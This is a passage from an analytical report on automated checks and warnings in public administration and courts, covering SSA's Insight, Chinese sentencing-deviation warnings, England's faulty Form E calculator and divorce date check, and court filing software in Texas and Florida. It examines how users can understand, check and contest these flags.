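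SSA could avoid this problem by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions, as suggested earlier for courts, without showing them Insight's flags.

### Users understood more flags than they accepted

The auditor surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight, and 302 replied (48%). Of these, 274 had used it at least once.

| | Appeals staff (204) | Hearing staff (70) | All users (274) |
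|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the issues described | 201 (99%) | 68 (97%) | 269 (98%) |
| Found them accurate | 163 (80%) | 56 (80%) | 219 (80%) |
| Found them useful | 155 (76%) | 48 (69%) | 203 (74%) |
| Worked faster with Insight | 75 (37%) | 7 (10%) | 82 (30%) |
| Worked more slowly | 15 (7%) | 16 (23%) | 31 (11%) |

Almost everyone said they understood the flags, but one in five did not find them accurate. Only five people said they did not understand the flags, so at least 50 of the 55 who answered "no" on accuracy were objecting to the content of flags they understood.

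This gap is not necessarily bad, because users who understand a flag can check it and reject it. If every user agreed with the system, it might be because they never checked its flags. But the survey doesn't show whether the people who disagreed were right. The 80% is the share of users who answered "yes" to a general question, not a measure of precision. Some of them may have seen many wrong flags and others hardly any.

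At least 16 people found the flags accurate but not useful, and 49 users complained in written comments that flags did not matter to their review. For example, an analyst might agree that a decision misstates a date but see that the claim would fail anyway. In that case, a longer explanation of the flag would not help, but ranking flags by their likely effect on the outcome might.

The difference in speed is probably due to when users see the flags. An appeals analyst has to look for errors anyway, and Insight's flags provide a place to start. A decision writer gets most of the feedback after finishing the draft and may have to rewrite part of it. For this reason, one user thought Insight would improve quality but not speed. A writer with a quota of drafts therefore has some reason to dismiss a correct flag.

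SSA planned to clarify the "precise meaning and limitations of each quality flag" and expected this to make users see the flags as more accurate. Telling users about a flag's limitations is useful, especially if that includes how often the flag is wrong. However, 98% of users already said they understood the flags, so misunderstanding can't explain most of their doubts about accuracy. Where the flags were wrong, SSA needed to correct the checks.

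Feedback from users could have helped with that, but only 97 of the 274 had reported a problem. Another 97 said there was no way to submit feedback, although Insight had an option for it. SSA described feedback rates as "fairly minimal".

### Who decides whether a flag states the policy correctly?

A flag can fail even when the software reads the decision correctly, if the policy it is based on is wrong or out of date. Specialists in the appeals office chose the policy links, and several of the office's teams checked them. But SSA's Office of Retirement and Disability Policy, which is responsible for consistent policy across the agency, had not reviewed the flags.

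One user described a fully favourable decision in which Insight flagged the finding on the claimant's remaining abilities, although the finding followed earlier feedback from the appeals office. If that account is right, the writer had received two conflicting instructions and could not tell from the flag which one to follow. The writer needed a ruling from somebody with authority over the policy, which an explanation of how the software found the passage would not provide.

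This is partly a problem with disability policy itself. Glaze and colleagues note that many SSA policies are open to interpretation, and that the agency spent years clarifying procedures and training staff before it introduced Insight. They think this work made users more likely to agree with the checks. If so, repeated disagreements about one flag could show the agency where its policy is still unclear, provided someone records them.

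The auditor recommended that SSA develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals, decide whether to make it mandatory for appeals analysts, and have the policy office review the flags. SSA agreed to all three in April 2019. Making Insight mandatory would reduce the bias that arises when analysts choose whether to use it, but it would also leave no group without Insight for comparison. An agency that wants to know whether its software works should therefore make that comparison before requiring its use.

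### Insight since the audit

SSA planned to extend Insight to refusals and to build it into all compatible decision templates in 2020. Insight was still in use at the hearing and appeals levels in April 2025, according to the *Phase One Report* (2025) of the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force on AI and disability benefits. The report quotes SSA's letter to Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked in August 2024 how the agency used AI. SSA told him that users remain responsible for checking the accuracy of Insight's output.

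The report warns that overreliance may grow with time. Staff tend to watch a new tool closely while testing it, but after several years, and under pressure from a backlog, they may defer to it more. If so, the Insight studies covered the period when overreliance was least likely.

It is unclear whether SSA has kept evaluating Insight. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how SSA oversees its computer systems as a whole. SSA officials said project staff monitored systems in operation and raised problems with senior managers, but GAO found no evidence of this in the minutes of SSA's investment review board.

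Insight's current status is also less certain than its status in 2025. SSA publishes an inventory of its AI uses through its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to list the AI systems they have retired as well as those they use, so a reader of the inventory should be able to tell a retired system from one the agency left out.

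AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent compilation of the 2025 entries, lists 33 AI uses at SSA, nine of them "high-impact". Agencies must test and monitor high-impact systems and give affected people a way to appeal. Across the government, agencies report an established appeal process for only 16 of 445 such systems. For 317 they give no answer, though a process may still exist. An SSA claimant can appeal a refusal whether or not software had a part in it, but the appeal doesn't necessarily reveal which flags the judge saw.

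SSA also plans to use similar alerts earlier in the process, flagging possible problems in the reasons for disability decisions while officials are still working on them, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. The project, supported by this federal fund for computer systems, would extend the National Case Processing System and IMAGEN, a tool that helps state examiners find evidence in medical records. Early alerts could help more claimants, because many people never appeal a first refusal, but they could also spread a mistaken reading of policy to far more cases.

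SSA has also told the National Academy of Social Insurance that it might use generative AI to help write decisions. If a language model drafted a decision and Insight flagged nothing, that would show only that the draft had passed Insight's checks. The draft could still get a medical report wrong while being internally consistent.

### What a claimant can find out

If the writer in the age example acts on the flag and corrects the draft, the claimant receives an award and has nothing to contest. If the writer dismisses the flag and the refusal goes out, knowing about the flag would help the claimant, since it points to a possible ground of appeal. An analyst might see the same flag later, but only if the claimant appeals or the case is selected for review.

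A flag can also hurt a claimant's case. SSA first made Insight mandatory for decisions in claimants' favour, and a correct flag on a draft award could lead the judge to refuse benefits instead. Most corrections may only improve the decision's reasons. But if a claimant did lose an award this way, the refusal would give the judge's final reasons, and the claimant might never learn that software had prompted the judge to reconsider.

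The public cannot look up the flags because *INSIGHT*, the Social Security Administration (SSA)'s entry for the system in the federal data catalogue, classes its data as non-public. The entry gives a general list of possible reasons, including personal and tax information. It also says that Insight's data on the content and quality of decisions could be used in other software, including models that detect fraud. If SSA did this, an error in reading one decision could contribute to a later fraud flag, and the claimant would have even less chance of tracing the error.

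It is reasonable to keep a database of other people's medical decisions private, but a claimant might still be allowed to see the flags in her own case. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal rules, people can request their own records from SSA's hearings and appeals system. It is unclear from the summary of that system's February 2026 changes whether those records include Insight's flags.

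SSA would have some reason to withhold flags on drafts. Judges need to be able to change their minds before they issue a decision, and a lawyer could use any false flag as a ground of appeal. Writers might also run the software less often if they expected the other side to read the results. These objections are weaker once the judge has issued a decision, particularly for flags about checkable facts such as a date of birth.

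Even without disclosing individual flags, SSA could publish a list of the checks and the precision of each, which would reveal nothing about anyone's medical history. A lawyer who knew that Insight checks age rules, and how often that check is wrong, could look for the same error in a client's decision. The National Academy of Social Insurance suggests that SSA explain to claimants when and how it uses AI. It also says AI could help staff write clearer refusals, for example by pointing out missing medical documents. In the age example, the most useful explanation for the claimant would be a sentence in the refusal giving her date of birth, the period the judge considered and the age rule the judge applied, all of which she could check herself without knowing that Insight exists.

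## Reports on Chinese courts: warnings when a judgment departs from similar cases

Software in some Chinese courts compares a judge's draft with other judges' decisions in similar cases and issues a warning if they differ too much, whereas Insight checks a decision for internal consistency and against written policy. To check a warning from the Chinese software, the judge needs to know which cases it chose and which features it matched. Most public information about the Chinese systems comes from court officials, legal scholars and journalists, and very little comes from independent measurement.

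### From a draft sentence to a warning

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu province that uses material from the case file to predict a sentence, then compares it with the judge's sentence. The platform issues a warning if the difference, expressed as a ratio, exceeds a fixed threshold.

An invented theft case shows how this could work. A judge drafts a sentence of 15 months. The software extracts three features from the file: 8,000 yuan stolen, a confession, and the money repaid. It then retrieves five cases with the same features, in which the sentences were 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 months, and predicts the average, 10 months. With a threshold of 30%, the expected range is 7 to 13 months. The draft's deviation is

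|15 − 10| / 10 = 50%,

so the judge's draft triggers a warning.

But suppose the thief has a previous conviction, which the software missed because it appears only in a scanned document. In five similar cases where the defendant also had a previous conviction, the sentences were 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 months. They average 15 months, so the judge's sentence does not deviate at all. If the warning shows only "50% above the predicted sentence", the judge cannot find the mistake. If it lists the features and links to the five judgments the software used, she can see that none of those defendants had a record.

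Published accounts contain little about whether real warnings include such a list. With some simpler tools, the judge at least knows which factors counted. In a drunk-driving case, for example, the judge selects factors such as blood alcohol level, and the software displays the average sentence in similar cases.

A fixed threshold works badly where sentences in similar cases vary a lot. If the sentences average 10 months and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 months, a threshold of 30% above or below the average flags about 13% of them. With a standard deviation of 4 months, it flags about 45%, even if every judge had good reasons for the sentence.

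Bai (2016), in *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, studied more than 140,000 traffic-crime cases and found over 8,000 different combinations of the circumstances that judges must consider by law. Bai's measure of how predictable the sentences were rose from 30.5% to 51.1% after Bai narrowed the discretion attached to each circumstance, and to 73.4% after Bai also controlled for how widely the sample varied. The result therefore depends heavily on how an analyst treats unusual cases, which are also the most likely to trigger a warning.

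### Who receives the warning

*Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, an early account in The Diplomat, reports that the software automatically sends the warning to the judge's superiors, mainly in criminal cases. Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官*, a study of how digital courts affect judges, also describes warnings that help court presidents and division heads supervise. Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, an analysis on a University of Cologne blog, describes warnings after which the judge must justify the draft to the court's leaders before proceeding. Practice probably differs between courts, since many have built or bought their own systems.

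Superiors used to review and approve judgments before judges could issue them, which allowed improper interference. The Supreme People's Court abolished that practice but worried that judges would then decide similar cases differently. This is partly why superiors now receive these warnings, which let them concentrate on a few cases instead of approving every judgment.

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes a platform in the city of Yibin that also requires superiors to give reasons for their decisions. The software flags sensitive cases, including those that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. A court leader must then choose a form of supervision from a list or decide against supervision, and the platform records the choice and the reasons. The leader may not change the ruling directly but can refer the case to a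 meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee.

Such a record could protect judges from informal pressure, because earlier research found that court leaders avoided registering their interventions. But Papagianneas relies on official reports about projects selected as models for other courts, and makes no claim about how the platforms have changed behaviour.

### The duty to search for similar cases

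Since 2017, the Supreme People's Court has also required judges to search for similar cases before they decide. Jiang and Sun (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律*, point out that the court's 2020 guidance limits the search to its own judgments and those of courts in the same province. They found that judges in richer regions treat the same sum of money as less harmful, which is a reason to compare judgments locally. This regional difference also means that a sentence may be unusual in one province but not in another.

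A judge who searches for similar cases can read the judgments and distinguish them from her own case, but a warning may show her only a number calculated from them. Both depend on whether the retrieved cases are really similar. According to The Diplomat's article, judges said the suggested cases were not similar enough to be of much use, though inexperienced judges were willing to learn from the software.

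By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had software that automatically suggested similar cases, according to official figures quoted by Fan. The figures don't show how relevant the suggestions were. In *从经验理性到数字理性*, Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), who work at a Shanghai district court, still found problems with the data, the algorithms and the way judges refer to the suggested cases. Among other changes, they propose adding deviation warnings. Unless the suggestions improve first, judges would have to explain why they departed from cases that weren't similar.

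### Evidence checks in Shanghai's 206 system

Shanghai's High People's Court and the technology company iFlytek developed the 206 system for criminal cases. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution service and police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. One function checks whether the file contains all the required evidence. An alert such as "No medical report on the victim's injury" would be easy to understand and check because it identifies what is missing.

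A Shanghai police officer quoted in a 2019 report claimed that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. A completeness check can catch omitted evidence, but a false witness statement would pass it as easily as a true one.

The system also recommends criminal sentences, which are much harder to check. Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports that it uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, they found that cases took 23% less time with AI assistance. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's support and 65.6% of those made without it.

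As with Insight, these figures don't show that the software helped, because prosecutors may have used it more in routine cases. Judges can use the 206 system too, so some of the agreement may come from a prosecutor and a judge following the same prediction.

Prosecutors may also show the prediction to a defendant during plea negotiations. They might say the likely sentence is three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. A defendant deciding whether to accept the offer therefore cannot find out whether the prediction took the victim's forgiveness into account.

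### When the judge must explain and the software need not

Press reports in 2022 described a rule requiring judges to give written reasons when they reject the software's recommendation. Luo describes a similar rule requiring judges to justify departures to court leaders. It is unclear how widely such duties apply. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI, which are guidance to all courts, allow users to opt out of AI services. But a judge who ignores a recommendation may still have to explain her decision if a warning reaches her superior.

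A duty to give reasons can improve decisions if it makes a judge look again at an unusual sentence. It can also show the court what to repair in the software, for example if ten judges write that it missed a previous conviction. However, unless the judge in the theft example knows how the software arrived at 10 months, she can defend her 15-month sentence only in general terms. She might write two pages about the seriousness of the theft when one line about the missing conviction would have been enough.

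The duty to explain also makes it less work to accept a warning than to reject it. If 50 of 100 warnings are wrong, judges who keep their drafts in those 50 cases must write 50 explanations, which they could avoid by changing the drafts. Experiments have shown that people can agree with software more often without deciding any better, and the extra writing gives judges another reason to agree. A court could reduce this imbalance by also requiring a short reason whenever a judge changes a draft after a warning, which would give it a record of both responses to compare.

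Neither kind of record would necessarily help the defendant. The 2022 opinions require AI systems to be interpretable, testable and open to examination by the relevant authorities, but do not specify whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI. If, after a warning, a judge raised a sentence from 6 to 10 months, the defendant might see only the reasons for the 10-month sentence.

### Consistency or conformity

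The courts' main argument is that similar cases should have similar results. Cui (2017) promoted AI on such grounds in *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* while president of Shanghai's High People's Court. More recently, Jia (2024) defended "digital courts" in *论数字法院*, supporting continuous quality checks and risk warnings provided judges remain in charge and the algorithms are reliable.

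Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed almost 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic crimes, and found that the judge hearing the case explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern. Only a few departed from it significantly, some of them for several types of crime. This supports reviewing a judge's record over many cases more strongly than it supports warning every judge about every unusual sentence, because most judges' unusual sentences may reflect unusual facts.

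The courts also hope to reduce corruption. According to The Decoder, the Supreme People's Court says its national system monitors cases for possible wrong decisions or corruption. An extremely light sentence from a bribed judge would trigger a warning, but one just inside the expected range would not. In the theft example, a bribe could reduce the sentence from 13 months to 7 without triggering one.

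Critics fear that judges will follow the pattern even when they have good reasons to depart from it. Fan argues that performance reviews and the risk of liability encourage judges to limit their own discretion and satisfy formal standards. Luo reports that judges in one Jiangsu court described a system that drafts whole judgments as offering "multiple-choice justice". Luo also worries that appeals will mean less if judgments already seem to have an algorithm's approval. Wang (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, adds that an accurately predicted sentence may still be unjust, since past judgments may have been unjust.

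Some designs would create more conformity than others. Suppose judges' drafts for one kind of theft are spread evenly between 6 and 14 months, and the software treats the middle 90% of the previous year's sentences as normal. In the first year, it warns about drafts below 6.4 or above 13.6 months. If every judge who receives a warning switches to the average of 10 months, the normal range in the second year is 6.8 to 13.2 months. By the fifth year it is 8 to 12 months, and half of all drafts trigger a warning, although the judges' own views of the cases have not changed. If the software instead warned about drafts more than 30% above or below the average, the normal range would stay at 7 to 13 months.

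The official answer to such worries, set out in the 2022 opinions, is that AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced it becomes, and that the decision-maker bears the responsibility. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" (Caixin Global, 2026). But the same opinions encourage software that warns of deviations and allow courts to use AI output as a reference when supervising judges.

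The rule therefore determines who is responsible for the judgment, but a warning can still influence it. Chinese judges remain responsible for the quality of their cases for life, so following the software may seem safer. Wu and Lin also warn that when something goes wrong, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer can each blame someone else.

### Almost no figures on accuracy

None of these sources reports the precision of a warning system in use, or how often judges changed a draft after a warning. Courts may have published such figures, but they are hard to find. Fan notes that the Supreme People's Court's plan for 2021 to 2025 set a target of at least 90% accuracy for software that assists judges. But as with the draft checker described earlier, overall accuracy doesn't show what share of warnings are correct.

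*人工智能辅助法官决策研究* comes closest to testing accuracy. It used 460,486 published judgments to predict sentences and identify unusual ones, and legal experts then examined two representative judgments that the method had flagged. Two cases are far too few to estimate precision, and they don't show how many unjustified sentences the method missed. Because the study used finished judgments, it also doesn't show how a judge would respond to a warning about a draft.

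Official statistics mostly measure time and volume. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports a 2022 claim by the Supreme People's Court's information centre that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third. This figure does not show whether judges use the warnings carefully, since a judge who accepts every warning without reading the file would also save time.

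A court could fill this gap by having independent judges recheck a sample of drafts, as suggested earlier for other alerts. It could also count how many drafts improved after a warning and how many got worse.

### Shenzhen lets the judge decide first

Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) contrasts Shanghai's approach, which concentrates on correcting errors, with the system in Shenzhen's courts. In Shenzhen, the judge first reaches a preliminary decision, then a language model drafts the reasons and the judge revises them. The system started in June 2024 and has since assisted with more than 600,000 cases. The Supreme People's Court has added the system's functions to a national platform, which 23 courts have tested.

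Deciding first should protect the judge from anchoring on a predicted result, and Wu and Lin recommend the same order. The protection is incomplete because the Shenzhen software also summarises the facts, identifies the disputed issues and suggests questions for the hearing before she decides. If it leaves out a fact, the judge may reach her preliminary decision without considering that fact.

Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about 20 judges and developers, also worries that the model may reinforce a mistake the judge would have noticed while writing the reasons herself, because it always produces well-organised arguments for her first view. Liu calls this an "echo of bias" and acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence for it. Unlike a deviation warning, which challenges the judge's first view, the drafted reasons start from her conclusion,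 so they may be persuasive without describing how she reached it.

The published results measure how many cases judges handle. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* cites court figures showing that Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of this increase of about 50% came from the software. The figures also don't show whether the judgments were right.

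People outside the courts need access to other judgments to check whether a sentence is really unusual. Chinese courts published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and almost 11 million in 2025, Yicai reports. Since January 2024, court staff have also had a national database that the public cannot search. Liu recommends publishing all judgments, which would give defence lawyers a better chance of finding the similar cases that a warning did not take into account.

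## Automated checks on court filings and forms

Most automated checks on court forms and filings only add up figures, compare dates or look for a case number, so they attract less attention than warnings about unusual judgments, which are controversial because they concern the decision itself. But in England and Wales, a calculator in a divorce form put the wrong total into thousands of court files, and a date check later let dozens of couples apply for divorce a day too early.

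### A divorce form that ignored debts

People who divorce in England and Wales use Form E to disclose their finances. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts, published the form online with a built-in calculator. In *Family Justice*, a statement to Parliament, justice minister Vara (2016) reported that the calculator had failed to deduct certain liabilities, so the form overstated some people's net assets.

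A badly worded label may have caused the error. Family Law's *Financial statement* reproduces an older version of the form, in which the summary lists seven amounts, A to G. D is the person's liabilities, and the other six are assets such as the home (A), personal assets (C) and pensions (F). The last line is labelled "TOTAL value of your assets (Totals A to G less D)". Since A to G already includes D, a programmer who followed the label literally would have added the debts and then subtracted them.

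Suppose someone has a share in a home worth £200,000, personal assets of £10,000, a pension worth £40,000 and debts of £60,000. The seven amounts, including the debts, add up to £310,000. Subtracting the debts (D) then leaves £250,000 instead of the correct figure of £190,000.

Nick Holmes suggested this cause in a comment on *The Form E Fiasco* (2016), a post on the family barrister's blog Pink Tape. It is a guess, but it fits the fault Vara described. The January 2023 version of HMCTS's *Form E* gives the formula as "A+B+C+E+F+G – D", which can be read only one way.

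The faulty formula was online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015, about 29 months in all. HMCTS staff checked 36,527 cases with a Form E from those periods and found a wrong total in 3,638 (10%). Of these, 1,403 were still open, so staff could warn the courts. In the other 2,235, HMCTS wrote to both parties, who could apply without a fee to have the order changed or set aside.

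Nobody knows how many settlements were unfair as a result. Parties often dispute the figures in Form E or replace them later in the case, so the number is probably much smaller than 3,638.

### Why lawyers and judges had not reported it

Nicola Matheson-Durrant, a lay adviser who helps people in court, found the error, which she said no solicitor, barrister or judge in the country had noticed. According to The Guardian's *Revealed* (2015), she had seen odd totals earlier that year but at first suspected her own computer or her clients'. The Ministry of Justice learned of the fault on 10 December 2015 and replaced the form four days later, but did not publicly admit the problem until 17 December.

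Contini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*, compares the form's users to drivers who take the engine for granted. They concentrated on filling in the boxes, and the form's official status assured them that it worked. In an earlier chapter, *The Elusive Mediation between Law and Technology* (2018), Contini calls the first problem "technical black-boxing", because users see only what goes in and what comes out, and the second "legal sealing", because official approval makes the result hard to question. (Contini's 2020 article gives the total duration as 18 months and implies that all the closed cases had to be reopened. Neither matches the Ministry's account.)

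The barrister who writes Pink Tape has a more ordinary explanation. Solicitors usually have their own software, and judges work through the figures themselves. A judge who found a wrong total would probably correct it without looking into it further, because people often make mistakes in arithmetic. Leask, writing for the law firm Ellis Jones, also thought that most family lawyers used other software. One Pink Tape reader objected that if a judge had pointed out the mistake, the litigant would have blamed the Ministry's form, and the fault would have been discovered.

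The barrister's explanation seems plausible to me as far as it concerns individual cases, but it also shows why the fault lasted.

A judge can correct a total without asking whether a person or software calculated it. The form showed the total without the steps behind it, so a software fault looked like a user's mistake. If it had shown "£310,000 − £60,000", a litigant with £250,000 in assets might have asked where the £310,000 came from.

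### One reading of a rule for everyone

Contini describes software as giving its users a "pre-packed" interpretation of the law. On paper, each person has to decide what "A to G less D" means, and most would subtract their debts because they know what the total is for. In software, the programmer chooses one reading for everyone who uses the form. The label then serves as an explanation of the total, and it was an unfaithful explanation for anyone who understood it in the ordinary way.

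The same error can also appear in other forms. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a letter of February 2016, Gove reported that an old version of Form E1, used in some other financial proceedings, had the same fault. Staff searched 459 cases and found three wrong totals. But a fixed formula produces the same error every time, so once someone has identified it, staff can search for every affected case.

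Contini contrasts the form with speech-to-text software in Italian courts. How the software works is far harder to understand than the form's simple calculation, but many judges display the transcript on a second screen, where the parties can compare it with what they have just heard and ask for corrections. Errors in a simple calculation can therefore be harder to correct than errors in an opaque model's output if the calculation is hidden and everyone can check the output.

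Responsibility also differs. The Ministry had to answer for its form, whereas a judge who signs a faulty transcript is responsible for not correcting it. Contini worries about this shift of responsibility from developers to users, which is most unfair when users cannot check the output.

### A date check that let applications through

From April to November 2022, an error in the automated validation on HMCTS's online divorce portal let people apply on their first wedding anniversary, a day too early (McFarlane and Roberts, 2024, judgment in *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples*). By law, nobody can apply for divorce until a year after the wedding, which courts take to mean a year and a day. A couple who married on 10 June 2021, for example, could apply from 11 June 2022.

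A judge noticed one such case in November 2022. HMCTS fixed the software and dealt with that case, but did not look for others. In April 2024 a legal adviser noticed another, and this time a search found 96. By then 79 couples had final divorce orders and at least 11 people had remarried, so the government had to ask the High Court to declare that the marriages were over. McFarlane and Roberts thought a proper search in 2022 would probably have prevented all or almost all of the 79 cases.

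A wrongly accepted application is harder to discover than a wrongly rejected one, because the applicant has no reason to complain. Court staff checked every application, and a legal adviser reviewed it before the first of two orders. The judges who made that order received lists of several hundred cases and had no time to consider each one. Any of these people might have assumed that the portal had already checked the date. A line such as "Married 10 June 2021; earliest application 11 June 2022; submitted 10 June 2022" would have made the error obvious to anyone who read it.

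Four of the 96 cases arose after the repair. The applicants had entered the wrong wedding date, and staff corrected it without noticing that the application was now too early. Software that repeated the check after every correction could have caught these cases.

### Filing robots in Texas

The Texas filing software mentioned earlier compares documents with the information that filers enter. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a vendor's presentation to the state's Judicial Council, describes five programs, or "robots", that work in sequence:

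1. The first picks up new filings from the queue.
2. The second downloads each document and determines its type.
3. The third compares the document with what the filer entered on the website.
4. The fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing.
5. The fifth updates the clerk's own records.

If a filer selects one case number and the document contains another, the third robot should detect the mismatch.

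It is less clear how much people check the software's decisions. The National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) describes a Texas court where staff review these decisions, though they spent less time doing so as the software improved. However, Tyler Technologies advertises "hands off processing" of over 40% of filings in Palm Beach County, Florida, and Texas Courts' *Data Committee Report* (2024) describes Tarrant County's robots as accepting filings themselves.

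The vendor's figures for Tarrant County cover April 2023 to April 2024.

| | County courts at law | Probate courts |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | 93,593 | 78,064 |
| Filings the software handled | 18,358 (19.6%) | 12,755 (16.3%) |
| Filings the software returned | 220 (1.2%) | 228 (1.8%) |

The low return rates could mean that filers made few mistakes, that the software handled mainly simple filings, or that it missed defects. The rates also don't show whether the returns were justified. The software returned 448 of 31,113 filings. Even if all of those returns were wrong, it could still have handled 98.6% of its filings correctly, which is better than the accuracy of almost 95% that NCSC reports. NCSC says the software's accuracy is better than human performance, but gives no figure for the clerks.

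The software's speed also caused a problem. When it ran all weekend, staff arrived on Monday to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting, and they felt permanently behind. The court now runs it only during working hours.

The Tarrant County District Clerk's office, which is separate from the offices in the table, returned 17,840 of 213,718 filings (8.3%) in the 2026 financial year to date, according to its *District Clerk July 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Among filings that opened a family case, it returned 1,647 of 7,283 (23%). The newsletter refers filers to the comments in the email that comes with each return.

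A Texas rule quoted in Rapid Legal's *Tarrant County, Texas eFiling Guide* (2024) bars clerks in civil cases from refusing a document because it does not conform to the filing rule. Clerks may identify the error and set a deadline for a corrected version.

### Closed lists in Florida and Arkansas

Florida has gone further and listed the only seven defects that can keep a document out of the court file. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rules of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2025) introduced the list, which took effect on 1 July 2025. The Duval County Clerk's *Important Notice for All Electronic Filers* (2025) told lawyers that clerks must put every other document on the court's docket. The Arkansas Administrative Office of the Courts' *Electronic Filing Rejection Policy* (2025), adopted in December 2025, lists different grounds for rejection from Florida's.

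| Defect | Florida | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong case number | Ground if the clerk cannot easily identify the right one | Ground |
| Missing or wrong case heading | Ground | Not listed |
| Unreadable document | Ground | Ground |
| Several documents filed as one, or one split into several | Ground | Not listed |
| Proposed order | Ground, with an exception | Not listed |
| Wrong case or wrong court | Not listed separately | Ground |
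| Unpaid fee | Not listed | Ground |
| Required cover form missing | Not listed | Ground |
| No space for the court's stamp | Not listed | Ground |
| Technical problem | Ground if the clerk's system cannot take the document | Ground if nobody can fix it |

Florida's remaining ground for rejecting a filing is a court order that bars it. Arkansas also tells its district courts to reject electronic citations for felonies outside their jurisdiction, and lets its appellate clerks reject filings on further grounds from their own rules.

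A filer can check a rejection against a closed list of permitted grounds without knowing how the software works. If a Florida clerk returned a document for "nonstandard margins", the filer could see that this is not one of the seven grounds. If the clerk returned it as a "blank document", the filer could open the file to check. In *Gharraee*, the California case described earlier, the company's lawyers had to show that a local ban on electronic appeal documents conflicted with statewide rules. A statewide list of permitted grounds would make such a conflict easier to spot.

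A closed list also restricts what developers can automate, because each check that blocks a filing must match a ground on the list. Any other check can only produce a warning. Lateness is not among Florida's grounds, so an alert such as "Appeal filed late" could lead a clerk to add a note to the docket, but a judge would decide whether to strike the document. Florida's rule also uses the portal's time stamp as the filing date for electronic documents, which would prevent the mistake in the late-appeal example, where the software used the acceptance date.

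The list's one weak point is its last ground, which includes any document that is "otherwise incapable of being filed" in the clerk's system. A filer cannot check this from outside the system, and a change to the software's settings could make an acceptable document defective. The clerk should at least have to name the limit, such as a maximum file size.

### Time to correct a defect

Arkansas requires staff to contact the filer and explain the problem before rejecting a filing, so that the filer can fix it. If the problem is not fixed, the rejection must include the authorised reason. The policy is generous, but it sets no deadline for corrections and does not settle whether a corrected document keeps its original date. It also fits poorly with software that rejects filings within minutes.

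In Florida, the filer receives the notice after the attempt to file has failed, but then has 30 days to act. She can submit a corrected document that is otherwise substantially the same, which counts as filed on the date of the first attempt, or ask the court to review the clerk's action. If she asks for review, the clerk must keep the document until the court decides.

Keeping the original filing date can matter more than getting a clear explanation. Suppose the litigant in the late-appeal example submits her notice on 4 June, the last day allowed, and learns on 8 June that it has a defect. Her corrected notice will be late unless it keeps the 4 June date, however clearly the clerk explains the problem.

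A useful notice under a rule like Florida's might read:

> We did not file your document because page 1 has the case number 2026-1475, but you selected case 2026-1457 on our website. If you send a corrected copy by 8 July, it will keep the filing date of 4 June. If you think this is our mistake, you have until the same date to ask the court to review it.

With both numbers, she knows what to compare. She can correct the number on page 1 if it is wrong, or ask for a review if the software misread a scanned digit. If the alert said only "wrong case number", she might check the website, find nothing wrong and submit the same document again. The Harris County District Clerk in Texas promises to notify filers of the type of error, which may not be enough in a case like this.

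### A simulation with no clerks or filers

*Reducing Pendency, Preventing Misuse* (Pathak, 2026) proposes attaching a one-page "explainability sheet" to alerts about filings in Indian court registries. The sheet would explain in plain language what the software checked, why, and how to contest the result. Pathak tested the design on 2,400 computer-generated filings. With a log of reasons, the registry handled 69% of filings without avoidable work for a judge. Adding the sheets raised that share to 75%.

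No clerk or litigant read any of the sheets, so this improvement can only reflect how Pathak set up the simulation. The result may show what would happen if explanations helped, but it isn't evidence that they do.

A court could test this on real filings by randomly sending either a short notice or a detailed one and counting how many filers correct the defect in time. If 70% of filers do so after a short notice, researchers would need about 2,500 returned filings to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 75% with the detailed one. Tarrant County's District Clerk returned seven times that many filings in less than a year.

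## Inquiries into benefit systems whose flags nobody could question

When court software wrongly returns a filing, the filer can often correct the problem within days. But in the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia, agencies that relied on automated flags demanded thousands of euros or dollars from people who owed little or nothing. Regulators, courts and public inquiries later used legal powers to obtain internal documents and question officials, so they learned far more about these systems than the people affected could.

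### A Dutch risk score without reasons

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and does much of its checking later, so parents may have to repay money long after they have spent it. In 2013 the office began using a risk classification model to choose which new claims and changes its staff should check by hand.

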